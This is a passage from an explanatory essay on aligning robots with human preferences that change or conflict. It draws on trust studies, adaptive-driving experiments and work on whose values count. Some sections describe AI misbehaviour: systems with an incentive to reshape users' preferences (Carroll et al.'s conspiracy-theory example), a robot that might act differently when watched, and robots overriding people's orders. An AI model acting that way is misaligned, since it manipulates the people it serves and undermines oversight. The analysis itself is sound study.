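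Other researchers have studied broader values, such as security or tradition, rather than trade-offs in a task. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, had 89 people plan a hostage rescue with five artificial agents. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, and each added remarks that reflected a different pair of the participant's values, from the most important to the least. People trusted agents more when they considered them more similar to themselves, with a rank correlation of 0.46. However, the attempt to control similarity failed. People rated the agent built on their third and fourth values as more similar to them than the one built on their top two. The finding is therefore only a correlation between two opinions about the same agent, and people may well assume that an agent they already trust has values like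 their own.

Li and Xu (2025), in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, controlled similarity more successfully. In the second of their two experiments, 116 people saw charts comparing their own values with those of two advisers, either both human or both artificial. In imagined decisions about money, health and personnel, people preferred advice from the more similar adviser of either kind. Similarity mattered equally for human and artificial advisers when the decision depended on facts, but it mattered less for artificial advisers when the decision depended on values. Li and Xu consider this a risk because people seem to be less watchful about a machine's values when those values matter most. Their participants knew almost nothing about the advisers except how similar they were, so the preference for the similar one would probably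 be weaker in a real decision.

In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), characters simulated by language models also tended to rate each other as more trustworthy after a conversation when their values were more similar. This is weak evidence about people because it may only reflect what the models learned from human writing.

### When the adviser disagrees

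Trust is useful in practice because it leads people to listen when a robot recommends something unexpected. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave participants ethical dilemmas about kidney allocation, either with no recommendation or with recommendations from an artificial adviser whose ethical preferences were similar or dissimilar to theirs. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants were more likely to change their decision if its preferences were similar to their own.

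This is evidence that sharing a preference does more than produce agreement, because the comparison covers only cases of disagreement. Yet the dissimilar adviser had the larger effect on decisions overall, probably because it disagreed more often. In a hypothetical example, a similar adviser that disagrees in 10 of 100 cases and persuades people in half of them changes 5 decisions. A dissimilar adviser that disagrees in 40 cases and persuades people in a quarter of them changes 10. Designers who judge advisers by how many decisions they change could therefore conclude that people trusted the dissimilar one more.

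Narayanan and colleagues also found that people yielded to the adviser because its recommendations displayed similar values, not because they perceived it as similar. The two-robot experiment by Pusceddu and colleagues is consistent with this, since a robot that only talked about human experience gained in loyalty ratings but had no measurable influence.

Even repeated agreement may not convince people that a machine shares their preference. In the four studies of *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* (2,604 participants), people who agreed with an artificial adviser's moral decision still expected more future disagreement with it than with a human adviser. A student might accept 36 recommendations out of 40 and still doubt that the robot would choose well in an unfamiliar building. The Michigan questionnaires measured trust but not whether students believed the robot shared their trade-off.

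### Beyond one game

All the participants in the Michigan experiments were students at one university, with an average age of 21 or 22, and most people in this game care more about health than time. That made the informed prior unusually good. Bhat and Shi expect personal adaptation to matter more where people differ more widely, which is plausible but untested. For example, if half a group had a health weight of 0.3 and the other half 0.9, a robot using the average of 0.6 would suit neither half. It would deploy above a 67 per cent threat, while the first half would never want to deploy and the second would want to above 11 per cent.

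The game also offered only two actions, so the robot and the person could not partly agree. A rehabilitation robot that chooses among ten levels of resistance can be off by one level, which a patient may forgive or not notice. More actions also make success harder to judge. Bhat and colleagues define success by comparing the recommended action with the only alternative, but a patient with ten options may be content with any that is good enough.

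There is little evidence from people who work with a system over time. In their review of research up to November 2023, McKinlay and colleagues discuss only two studies in which people explored or worked with a system to assess its alignment. They conclude that researchers do not yet understand well how continuing interaction affects alignment. The Michigan students spent at most 25 minutes of mission time with each robot, and the robots treated a student's preference as fixed throughout.

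## Keeping the robot aligned when preferences change

A rehabilitation patient who has exercised at resistance level 5 for three weeks turns the dial down to 4. Weeks of soreness may have worn her down, so that she now accepts an extra point of pain only if it shortens her recovery by five days, when three used to be enough. Or her knee may be swollen this morning, so that level 5 hurts far more than it did yesterday. Or her doctor may have told her that hard exercise could tear the repaired ligament.

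Her trade-off has changed only if the soreness wore her down, in which case the robot should give pain more weight. If her knee is swollen, the circumstances have changed, so the robot should keep her weights, revise its forecast of how much each level will hurt, and return to level 5 when the swelling goes down. If it treats the swelling as a change in her weights, it will keep her at level 4 after her knee has recovered. If the doctor warned her, she has learned something about the risks, so the robot should update its model of what she believes and, if the doctor is right, its own estimate of the danger.

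Time pressure causes the same confusion in the search task. Suppose a soldier with a health weight of 0.8 has 60 seconds left to search two buildings, with threats of 50 and 80 per cent. Each search takes 20 seconds, plus 15 if he deploys the armoured robot. (Apart from the 15 seconds, these figures are invented.) Using the robot at both would take 70 seconds, so he deploys it at the more dangerous building and enters the other without it, although he would normally deploy it at any threat above 25 per cent. From that choice alone, the robot would infer a health weight of at most about 0.67. But he cares about injury as much as before, and skipped the second deployment only because it would have left a building unsearched.

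In the University of Michigan announcement, Bhat named fixed preferences as the next assumption the team wanted to remove. The announcement's example is a soldier who takes more risks because little time remains. The Michigan reward function can't represent this, because it penalizes each second equally from the first minute to the last. If its designers added a penalty for unsearched buildings, the same weights would lead to more risk-taking near the deadline. A robot could then handle the example by modelling the deadline, without assuming that the soldier's weights had changed.

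### Why late changes take so long to register

A robot that treats the weights as fixed has trouble detecting when they change. After each choice, the procedure used by Bhat and colleagues multiplies the probability of each possible weight by a factor, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If the threats and the soldier's trust are the same throughout, 20 cautious choices followed by 20 hurried ones produce the same estimate as those 40 choices in any other order.

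Suppose every building has a 60 per cent threat, the soldier decides for himself, and the robot's estimate allows only health weights of 0.3 and 0.7. For the first 20 buildings his weight is 0.7, and he deploys the armoured robot at 15 of them. Then his weight drops to 0.3, and he walks into every building after that without it. Under the Michigan formulas with κ set to 1, he would have to walk into 46 buildings before the robot's estimate favoured 0.3 over 0.7, but only 20 are left.

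Allowing only two weights exaggerates the delay, because the robot has to abandon one before it can adopt the other. If it considers every weight from 0 to 1, as the Michigan robot does, its estimate falls gradually from about 0.7 to about 0.6 by the end of the mission, a weight the soldier never had.

### Forgetting, expecting change and asking again

The robot can discount old evidence. With a discount of 10 per cent per building, it counts the latest choice in full, the one before at 90 per cent, the one before that at 81 per cent, and so on. Its evidence therefore never adds up to more than ten buildings' worth.

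The robot can also model the change itself. For example, before each building it can assume a 1 per cent chance that the soldier has switched from one weight to the other. It then never starts a building more than 99 per cent sure that he is still cautious, however many cautious choices it has seen. If the weights drift gradually, the robot can shift a little probability from each weight to its neighbours before each update.

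The table applies these methods to the example with two weights. The last column covers a different soldier, whose weight has been 0.3 all along. After walking into 20 buildings, he deploys once by pressing the wrong key.

| How the robot treats old evidence | Buildings before it favours the new weight | Belief in 0.7 after one wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it at full force | 46 | almost 0% |
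| Discounts it by 10% per building | 10 or 11 | 0.1% |
| Discounts it by 20% per building | 5 or 6 | 31% |
| Allows a 1% chance of a switch per building | 3 | 65% |

A robot that responds quickly to a real change in preference will also react strongly to a mistake. The designer has to choose a discount rate or a probability that the preference switches, and the right value depends on how often people's preferences change, which is unknown at the start. Discounting also reduces the weight of good evidence about people whose preferences haven't changed. If the robot discounts its prior as well, what it learned from earlier players also loses weight. At a discount of 10 per cent per building, the prior keeps only about an eighth of its weight after 20 buildings.

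Asking a person can reveal why their choices changed, which neither method can do. If the patient says that she would still accept a point of pain to save three days, the robot should look for another cause, such as a swollen knee or a worrying conversation with the doctor. The Michigan team asked participants for their preference before each mission, but a preference may also shift during one. More frequent questions would take time and attention that a soldier may not have.

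A robot can limit interruptions by waiting for the person to object. In *User-Driven Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) treated changing preferences as a source of uncertainty in automated driving and let users give feedback when the car's behaviour dissatisfied them. Adapting to this feedback improved satisfaction in a study with 20 participants. However, complaints reveal some changes in preference more reliably than others. A passenger who has come to dislike speed will probably complain about a fast car, but one who has come to tolerate speed may not complain about a slow one.

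### Cars that change how they drive

Passengers' wishes can change during a single journey. A patent, *Adaptive trust calibration* (2025), attributes such changes to the driver's trust and experience and to the situation on the road. Mood may also affect preferences. *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs* (Zheng, Akash and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that used video clips to put drivers in different moods. Excited drivers were more likely to prefer an aggressive driving style, and calm drivers a conservative one. A car that quickly discarded old evidence would have to relearn each preference whenever the corresponding mood returned.

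*Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences* (Natarajan, Akash and Misu, 2022) studied cars that adapt to their users' current preferences. According to Bhat and colleagues, people trusted cars more when the cars continuously matched their changing preferences. Zheng and colleagues, whose team included two of the same researchers, cite the study for a strong correlation between trust in the car and the preferred driving style. That correlation alone would not show whether a matching style raises trust or people who trust a car want it to drive differently.

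The later team took its driving parameters from that study and compared several ways of adapting. Thirty-six people each took six automated drives of about ten minutes in a simulator, with eight events per drive, such as a pedestrian crossing or a left turn. The car had four driving styles, ranging from the most defensive, with a speed setting of 11 metres per second and a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, to the most aggressive, with 14 and 5. Participants could press a pedal to take over whenever they felt unsafe or uncomfortable.

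In two of the six drives, the car kept a fixed driving style. In two others, participants chose whether it should drive more aggressively, more defensively or the same, and the car moved one level in the direction they chose. In the remaining two, participants rated the change in their trust on a scale from −2 to +2. The car became more aggressive when their ratings added up to +2 and more defensive when they added up to −2.

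*Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment. Participants preferred the drives that adapted to their trust, and took over from the car less often in those drives than in drives that were fixed or adapted to stated preferences. This is surprising because a car that asks people what they want should match their preferences better than one that infers them from trust.

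One possible reason is that people wanted different styles at different events. Lee and colleagues found that participants preferred more aggressive driving at events involving pedestrians than at those involving traffic. The events came in random order, so a participant's answer after a pedestrian event could set the style for a left turn across traffic, where they preferred less aggressive driving. The car treated a preference that depended on circumstances as a lasting change. The trust-based drives had the same fault, but their style changed only after one strong answer or two mild ones in the same direction, so they may have reacted less to passing wishes. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

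*Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* also found that preferences varied with the scenario as well as with trust. To account for this, the neural network in the patent uses the current style, the type of event and whether the driver took over to predict how the preferred style will change. The system can therefore learn that someone wants more caution at certain junctions without making the car more cautious everywhere.

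Zheng and colleagues tried to identify people's preferred driving style without asking them. They calculated 89 measurements from where participants looked, how hard they gripped the wheel, how close their feet were to the pedals, their heart rate and other signals, then trained models on the 28 participants with complete data. All the kinds of signal proved useful. But the car still has to work out whether a foot hovering over the brake means that the driver dislikes the style or has just seen a child near the kerb.

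Some apparent changes in preference may not be real. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants had difficulty telling the car's driving styles apart, so differences between one person's answers may be partly noise. People may also still be discovering what they like. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) cites earlier research in which people settled on stable preferences once they had intuitive controls.

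A change of role can also look like a change of preference. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) found that people wanted an automated car to drive more defensively than they did themselves. This is consistent with earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. A car that learned someone's weights from their own driving would therefore drive too aggressively for them from the first journey, even if that person never changed.

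### Adapting without becoming unpredictable

Every adjustment can also make the robot harder to predict. Suppose a robot adviser lowers its estimate of the soldier's health weight from 0.75 to 0.7, which raises its threshold for deploying the armoured robot from 33 to 43 per cent. If the drone reports a 40 per cent threat at two buildings, one before the adjustment and one after, the adviser will recommend deploying the armoured robot at the first but not the second. The soldier may conclude that the adviser is unreliable, although each recommendation followed from its best estimate of what he wanted.

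Unpredictability might explain why students in one Michigan experiment were less willing to rely on the robot that adopted their weights. Zheng and colleagues cite a driving study in which people considered a defensive style more trustworthy than an aggressive one, mainly because they found it easier to predict. The defensive style's advantage could shrink if the car kept changing how defensive it was.

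A robot can change its advice less often by waiting until several choices indicate the same shift in the person's preferences, but its advice then relies on outdated weights in the meantime. It can also announce the change, for example by telling the soldier that it will now recommend deploying only above 43 per cent, so that he can object if the robot has misread him. An announcement interrupts him, so it makes more sense for a lasting change than for every small revision.

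### When the robot changes the preference

So far, the person's preference has changed for reasons outside the robot's control. But a robot that advises someone for months may also influence what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of decision-making to cover this. At each step, the person has a "cognitive state" that determines how they evaluate what the machine does, and the machine's actions can change that state. The cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so it changes when a patient comes to mind pain more or learns of a danger. A swollen knee would be part of the state of the world instead.

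In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and values the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. If the system adds up his rewards as he judges them at the time, its best policy over three or more exposures is to keep showing him the material, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive, because they score each step by how the user responds at that moment.

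The weighted reward function in the search task would create such an incentive too. At a building with a 40 per cent threat, a soldier with a health weight of 0.8 expects to lose 2 even if he makes the better choice and deploys. If his weight fell to 0.1, he would walk in and expect to lose only 0.4 by his new weights. If it rose to 0.95, he would deploy and lose 0.5. People who care about only one of two conflicting goals are easier to satisfy. A robot that could influence the soldier's weight, and scored itself by his current weights, would therefore gain by making him reckless or extremely cautious. (The figures apply the simulation's penalties; nobody has reported such behaviour in the Michigan experiments.)

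The Michigan robot doesn't plan to change how the soldier weighs the conflicting goals, since it treats that weight as fixed. It could gain an incentive to do so if designers added a model of how advice changes people's weights and let the robot use it in planning. To avoid this, they could let the robot use the model only to estimate the soldier's weight, not to choose its advice. The robot might still influence the soldier by accident, but it wouldn't calculate which weight would be easiest to serve.

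Carroll and colleagues show that another apparent solution, judging everything by the person's original preferences, can cause "lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he stops believing them, because it judges every later step by those first preferences. In another example, adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into that life. A rehabilitation robot that kept to a frightened patient's initial preferences could likewise hold her back after she had gained confidence.

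Mathematics alone may not settle which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one where a patient hates her first hard session but comes to enjoy later ones. They compared eight ways of defining the best behaviour when preferences change, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. All eight had flaws. Some encouraged unwanted influence, while others were so cautious that in many situations the machine would have to do nothing. Planning over a shorter period reduces some incentives to influence people but can create others. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of changing preferences.

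A robot may influence a person's choices without changing the weights she gives her goals. Lee and colleagues found that people who trusted the car more preferred a more aggressive driving style. A passenger who accepts a higher speed after watching the car brake safely many times may value safety as much as before but have learned that the speed is less dangerous than she feared. But if she came to trust the car on easy roads, her new belief may be wrong on harder ones.

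### The right plan and the wrong movement

A robot with an up-to-date estimate of the person's weights can still fail to act on it. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) discuss robots that take instructions for many kinds of physical work, such as cooking, cleaning and repairs. In one example, a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips but grips the bag so hard that it crushes them. They call this action misalignment. In reasoning misalignment, the plan itself is wrong. A robot's reasoning and actions can also contradict each other, as when it produces a sensible plan and then does something else, or does the right thing for the wrong reason.

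This limits what a check of the robot's plans or weights can establish. Suppose someone would rather wait longer than have things broken. The robot may report the right weights for speed and damage and choose a slow, careful plan, yet still crush the bag of chips because its hand closes too hard. A tester who only asked about its preferences would pass it. To catch the fault, the tester has to measure what the person cares about in the movement itself, such as grip force and the condition of the chips. Watching the movement isn't enough on its own, since a robot that acts correctly for the wrong reason may fail when conditions change. Sinha and colleagues warn that such mismatches complicate oversight and make failures harder to anticipate. They also raise the possibility that a robot could behave differently when people are watching.

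A single test before delivery is a weak guarantee of alignment, particularly for a robot that keeps learning. Its estimate of how the person weighs the goals may change after the test, and its movements may change if the manufacturer updates the software or a joint wears out. Someone has to keep comparing the person's current preference with both the robot's plan and the result. Logs of each would help locate a fault, but a home robot would then record intimate details of its owner's life, and Sinha and colleagues count privacy among the risks of such machines.

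Faulty movement can also corrupt what the robot learns. The patient who turned the dial down from 5 to 4 may have done so because the motor had begun to jerk at level 5. If the robot observes only the dial, it will infer that she minds pain more and give her easier exercises, when she needs the motor repaired.

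## Whether a robot should adopt the person's preference

A robot that knows a patient's trade-off between pain and recovery doesn't have to use it. It could use her doctor's instead, or an average of earlier patients' trade-offs. The argument for adopting hers has three premises:

- The pain and the waiting are her own.
- No fact outside her fixes how many days of recovery a point of pain is worth.
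- If the losses are a person's own and no outside fact fixes the exchange rate between them, the person's own rate should govern.

The premise about outside facts holds up well for pain and time. A physiotherapist can measure how fast a knee heals under each programme, but no measurement shows that a point of pain is as bad as three days' delay. A survey wouldn't show it either, even if most patients said they would accept a point of pain to save three days. Gabriel argues that we can't work out what we ought to do by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken.

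By the same reasoning, the patient's past choices don't prove that her rate is correct, so the argument for using it has to rest on her standing to decide. She will feel the pain and live through the extra days, and a robot that used another rate would replace her judgement with one that is no better founded. This argument is weaker if someone else knows better or also bears a loss.

### Mistaken orders and mistaken beliefs

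Suppose the patient keeps the resistance at 3 because she thinks soreness means that her ligament is tearing. If she knew the soreness was harmless, she would choose 6 at the same exchange rate between her goals. A robot that copied her choice of 3 would serve her badly. It should correct her belief and adopt her exchange rate, because her mistake about the soreness does not justify replacing the weights she gives her goals.

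Milli and colleagues studied when a robot does better by acting on inferred preferences than by following orders. In their model, a person gives an order for each of a series of separate decisions, and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. Both receive the same reward, a weighted sum of features, but only the person knows the weights. The person sometimes gives a poor order, but the worse an order is, the less likely they are to give it. The researchers prove that if the robot has a correct model of the person and acts on the average of its current beliefs about the weights, its expected reward is at least as high as that of a robot that always obeys. The two rewards are equal only if the person always gives the best order.

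The robot gains by drawing on many orders, because any single order may be a mistake. If a patient has chosen level 5 in 20 sessions and asks for level 9 one evening when she is tired, her earlier choices are better evidence of her trade-off than that one order. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot eventually gained more from people who made more mistakes, but this took longer because their orders were poorer evidence. It also became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

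The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose one exercise causes 2 points of pain and saves five days of recovery, while another causes 4 points and saves three days. The patient orders the second because it lets her practise kneeling, which she needs for gardening. The first exercise is better for both pain and recovery time, so no trade-off between them explains her order. A robot that considers only those two features will treat the order as a mistake and override it. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than obedient ones. Extra, irrelevant features made robots more obedient and did no lasting harm, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

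They also propose a way for the robot to detect the problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders, for example, and checks whether the weights that best explain each order on its own would have led it to the same action. With the right features, they nearly always would. If they often would not, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing.

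The check uses the weights that make the orders most probable, known as the maximum likelihood estimate. The best action under this estimate also stays the same if the robot misjudges how error-prone the person is, because the misjudgment scales all the estimated weights by the same factor. The Michigan robot averages over its beliefs instead, so the same misjudgment could change which action it chooses.

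These results support acting on a person's preferences rather than her literal orders. They don't show that the robot should serve those preferences, because the model assumes that the person's weights are the right standard. The model also treats her errors as random, so a patient who always mistook soreness for damage would still mislead the robot.

### Haste, pressure and poor options

A patient in the middle of a painful exercise may want to stop whatever the consequences, then regret it an hour later. The robot can let her stop and ask again when she has rested. A hasty choice matters more when she can't undo it. If she wants to rush back to running on a half-healed ligament, the robot has a good reason to wait for a second answer, because a day's delay does much less harm than another operation. Asking again doesn't override how she weighs her goals, but it does assume that her answer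 should count for more when she is calm. She could reasonably object if the robot kept asking until she gave the answer it expected.

Pressure is harder to handle because it may come from real circumstances. Suppose she accepts severe pain because her employer will dismiss her unless she returns within a month. If the threat is real, she could lose her job if the robot ignores it and gives her gentle exercises. Following her preference is probably still the best the robot can do, even if the threat is unjust. If her brother invented the deadline to hurry her, the robot or her therapist should correct her false belief.

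The problem is deeper when poor care has taught a patient to want little, because better information may not change her preference. A robot could offer her a trial of a better programme so she can compare it with the old one. If she still preferred the old one, a designer who overruled her would need a standard for judging which preferences deserve respect. It isn't enough that poor care shaped her preference, because past experience shapes everyone's preferences, including the doctor's, which might replace hers.

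### When the mission or the bill is someone else's

In the search task, the soldier bears the risk of his own injury, but his caution delays the whole team and any hostages waiting at the end of the street. He should therefore not be the only one to decide how much delay is acceptable to protect him from injury.

Bhat and colleagues write that aligning a robot with a person's values may benefit that person considered in isolation, but that nobody knows whether those values are best for the team's task. They also suspect that matching an extremely cautious person's values could reduce both performance and trust.

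Their experiments couldn't settle the question because they scored each mission with the participant's own weights. A robot that adopted a cautious soldier's preference could therefore raise the mission's score under his weights while lowering it under those of a commander who cared more about time.

If the commander has legitimate authority over the mission, the robot should take the commander's weights into account. But the soldier is the one who would be injured, so there should be some risks that the robot won't recommend based on the commander's weights alone.

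Paying for something gives a more limited claim. Suppose an insurer will fund 20 rehabilitation sessions, but the patient would prefer a gentle programme of 30. The insurer can limit what it pays for, and the robot should then help her choose among the programmes she can afford. This limit changes her options without changing how much weight she gives to pain. If the clinic lowered the robot's weight on pain without telling her, so that she finished in 20 sessions, the insurer would save the same money, but she would wrongly believe that the advice reflected her own preference.

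### Costs that fall on other people

The losses to other people may not appear in an inferred reward function at all. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, illustrate this with an agent in a shop. The agent can buy a trinket for 30 dollars that is worth 60 to it, or take it without paying and risk a penalty of 100. Apart from a small deduction for time spent in the shop, buying gains the agent 30, while stealing gains it an average of 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. Stealing is therefore the better choice for the agent whenever that chance is below 30 per cent, and a robot that infers its rewards by watching such an agent will learn to shoplift.

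The robot infers the thief's preference correctly, so the inference isn't the problem. Adding the shopkeeper's loss as a feature wouldn't help, because the robot would learn from the thief's choices to give that loss no weight.

Norms that depend on past events cause a different problem. For example, a nursing robot should stay out of a resident's room if she has refused its help and enter if she has called for it. If the robot's description of the situation records only that it is outside her door, any reward function based on that description has a best policy that always picks the same action. A robot following that policy will break a norm half the time if the two cases are equally common. Arnold and colleagues prove this with a similar abstract example. Designers can add the relevant history to the description, but they need something other than inverse reinforcement learning to determine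 which history is relevant. If they record everything, the robot never meets the same situation twice and can't generalise.

Arnold and colleagues also want robots to account for their actions by giving their intentions and reasons, the norms they followed, and what they would have done in other circumstances. A robot adviser with a health weight of 0.8 can report that it would have recommended going straight in if the threat had been 20 per cent. But a nursing robot that has learned only to imitate caregivers can't explain why a resident's refusal matters, and staff would find it hard to correct the robot by talking to it.

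Arnold and colleagues instead propose a hybrid, in which designers write norms in a logical language and the robot maximises reward only among the actions that satisfy the norms as far as possible. In a small grid with two destinations, for example, a norm forbids the one that is easier to reach, so the robot learns to go to the other. People could also teach such norms in words. Arnold and colleagues accept that nobody could write out all of morality by hand, and suggest that robots might learn some norms from examples.

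A later paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, describes a method for extracting explicit rules from the paths people take. These rules should be easier to inspect than a reward function, but rules learned from shoplifters would still permit theft. Writing a norm down isn't enough on its own. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a robot also has to capture the norm's purpose, which takes common-sense inference as well as data.

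These are strong objections to learning all of ethics from behaviour, but not to letting a patient decide how to weigh her own pain against her own recovery. A clinic could forbid the robot to take another patient's appointment for her, whatever she prefers, and still have it choose her exercises according to how she weighs pain against recovery.

### Averaging two soldiers

Sometimes one decision affects several people, each with a claim to decide how the goals are traded off. Suppose two soldiers enter every building together, one with a health weight of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. On the simulation's scale, the first wants to deploy the armoured robot when the chance of a threat is above 11 per cent, and the second never wants to deploy it. If the adviser averages their weights to 0.7, it recommends deploying the robot when the chance is above about 43 per cent.

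Each soldier gets his way at only some buildings, and no single recommendation is a compromise between them. At a 40 per cent threat, the adviser recommends going straight in, which the cautious soldier expects to be 3.6 times as bad as deploying. At 60 per cent, it recommends deploying, which the other soldier considers a waste of time.

The adviser could also average something other than the weights. The cautious soldier would give up 9 units of time to save a unit of health, and the other soldier would give up 1. The three averages below all follow from these two preferences but lead to very different advice.

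| What the adviser averages | The two soldiers' values | Average | Recommends deploying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of time per unit of health | 9 and 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Health weights | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 43% |
| Thresholds | 11% and 100% | 56% | 56% |

Averaging the weights is equivalent to adding the two soldiers' rewards. This may not be fair, because it assumes that a unit of reward means the same to both soldiers. The researchers defined each soldier's weights to sum to 1, so the total doesn't measure how strongly either soldier feels.

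A soldier can also pull the average towards their own preference by exaggerating. If the cautious soldier claims a weight of 1, the average rises to 0.75 and the threshold falls to 33 per cent. If there were a third soldier with a weight of 0.8, the adviser could use the middle of the three weights instead. At every threat level, at least two of the three would then be content with its advice, and the cautious soldier would gain nothing by claiming 1. But using the middle weight treats all three equally, which may be unfair if only one of them goes through the door.

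### Whose values count in a nursing home

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied such conflicts at a nursing home in Switzerland. The planned robot would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments and accompany them to the therapy room. The researchers recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks and explained their choices. The researchers also held focus groups with staff and residents.

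The groups disagreed about what should happen when a resident refuses therapy. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the resident before accepting a refusal, and one therapist described trying at least twice. But one relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide", and all the groups agreed that the resident has the final word.

Residents and caregivers disagreed about whether residents should walk back to their rooms alone. Some residents wanted to, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. Caregivers feared that residents who couldn't judge the danger would fall or get lost, and one said that safety should come first. Other residents could also be affected, since staff who are searching for a missing resident can't care for anyone else. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff,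 who can step in. The robot then doesn't overrule anyone, but the caregiver who receives the message has to make the hardest decision, which is whether to intervene.

Some people have a legitimate interest in how the robot behaves even though they never use it. The relatives objected to the robot using family information for small talk, even if a resident might enjoy the conversation. A robot that adopted only the resident's preference would ignore the relatives' privacy.

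The study shows which values conflict at one home but not how much of one value people would give up for another. Nobody tested the proposed solutions either. Zhong and Schmiedel cite an earlier project that reduced a conflict by changing the technology. Medical staff and caregivers had disagreed about filming older people in the bathroom to detect falls, so the designers developed a system that analyses joint movement without storing the camera's images. Where such a solution exists, it is better than any choice of weights, because it leaves less to trade off.

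### Value conflicts on the road

AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes how Astrid Rakow and four other researchers propose to handle value conflicts in traffic. Engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated vehicle may operate, such as road type, weather and speed. The researchers want them to also specify which values take priority in each context, and when the vehicle should hand a decision to someone else. For example, safety might always come before comfort. Punctuality might come before saving energy on the way to an important meeting, but after it on a leisure trip. Where neither value has clear priority, the vehicle could leave the choice to its passenger or a fleet manager.

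This makes the priorities visible before anyone gets hurt and lets designers look for likely conflicts while they can still change the vehicle. But a strict order of priority that ranks arrival time above fuel use would have the car burn any amount of fuel to arrive a second earlier. Handing over control also takes time. In the AIhub article's opening example, a dog runs into the road and the car has a fraction of a second to choose between swerving towards an oncoming car, hitting a barrier and hitting the dog. No passenger can decide that quickly, so somebody has to settle the priority in advance. That decision also affects the dog and the oncoming driver, who have no part in making it.

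### Standards, limits and disclosure

Instead of having its robot adopt each patient's preference, a clinic could set one professional standard, such as accepting a point of pain only if it saves at least three days of recovery. Someone would be answerable for the standard, patients couldn't gain by exaggerating, and the robot wouldn't have to learn anything about them. But suppose an exercise adds two points of pain and saves five days. The standard rules it out because two points would have to save six days, although a patient who would accept a point of pain to save two days wants it. How much this matters depends on how widely patients differ. In the Michigan experiments, students trusted a robot with fixed weights close to most students' preferences as much as one with personalized weights.

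The adviser could also follow the person's weights within limits. A commander might order soldiers always to deploy the armoured robot above a 70 per cent threat and never below 10 per cent. Between these limits, the adviser would use the soldier's own weight. The limits would not affect the choices of a soldier with a weight of 0.9. A soldier with a weight of 0.5 would have to deploy the robot at the most dangerous buildings, and one with a weight of 0.95, whose threshold is about 5 per cent, would have to enter without it where the threat is between 5 and 10 per cent.

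Bhat and colleagues suggest a middle ground between matching a person's values and ignoring them. Limits are one way to provide it, and a blend of weights is another. If the adviser used a weight of 0.8, halfway between the cautious soldier's 0.95 and a commander's 0.65, it would go against the soldier's preference at every threat level from 5 to 25 per cent. Limits interfere less, and the commander can give a reason for each one, such as the hostages' need for a quick rescue. They also fit the hybrid that Arnold and colleagues propose, in which norms rule out some actions and the robot chooses among the rest by reward. For a patient's own pain and recovery, following the patient's preference within limits seems best, provided that the clinic uses limits only to prevent lasting injury or to protect other people.

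An adviser can also disclose the disagreement and leave the choice to the person. At a 40 per cent threat, it could tell the soldier that his own weights favour deploying and the commander's favour going straight in. He would know that he and the commander disagree about the trade-off, not about the danger. One of the Michigan robots had its own weights and an estimate of the participant's, so it could have done something similar, but it displayed only a recommendation.

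Disclosure takes time, and it can influence the person's choice. A patient who hears that the clinic would push her harder may take this as an instruction. A robot that does the work itself also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. It can wait when that is safe. Otherwise, its designers have to choose a default, and an action the person can undo later is usually safer.
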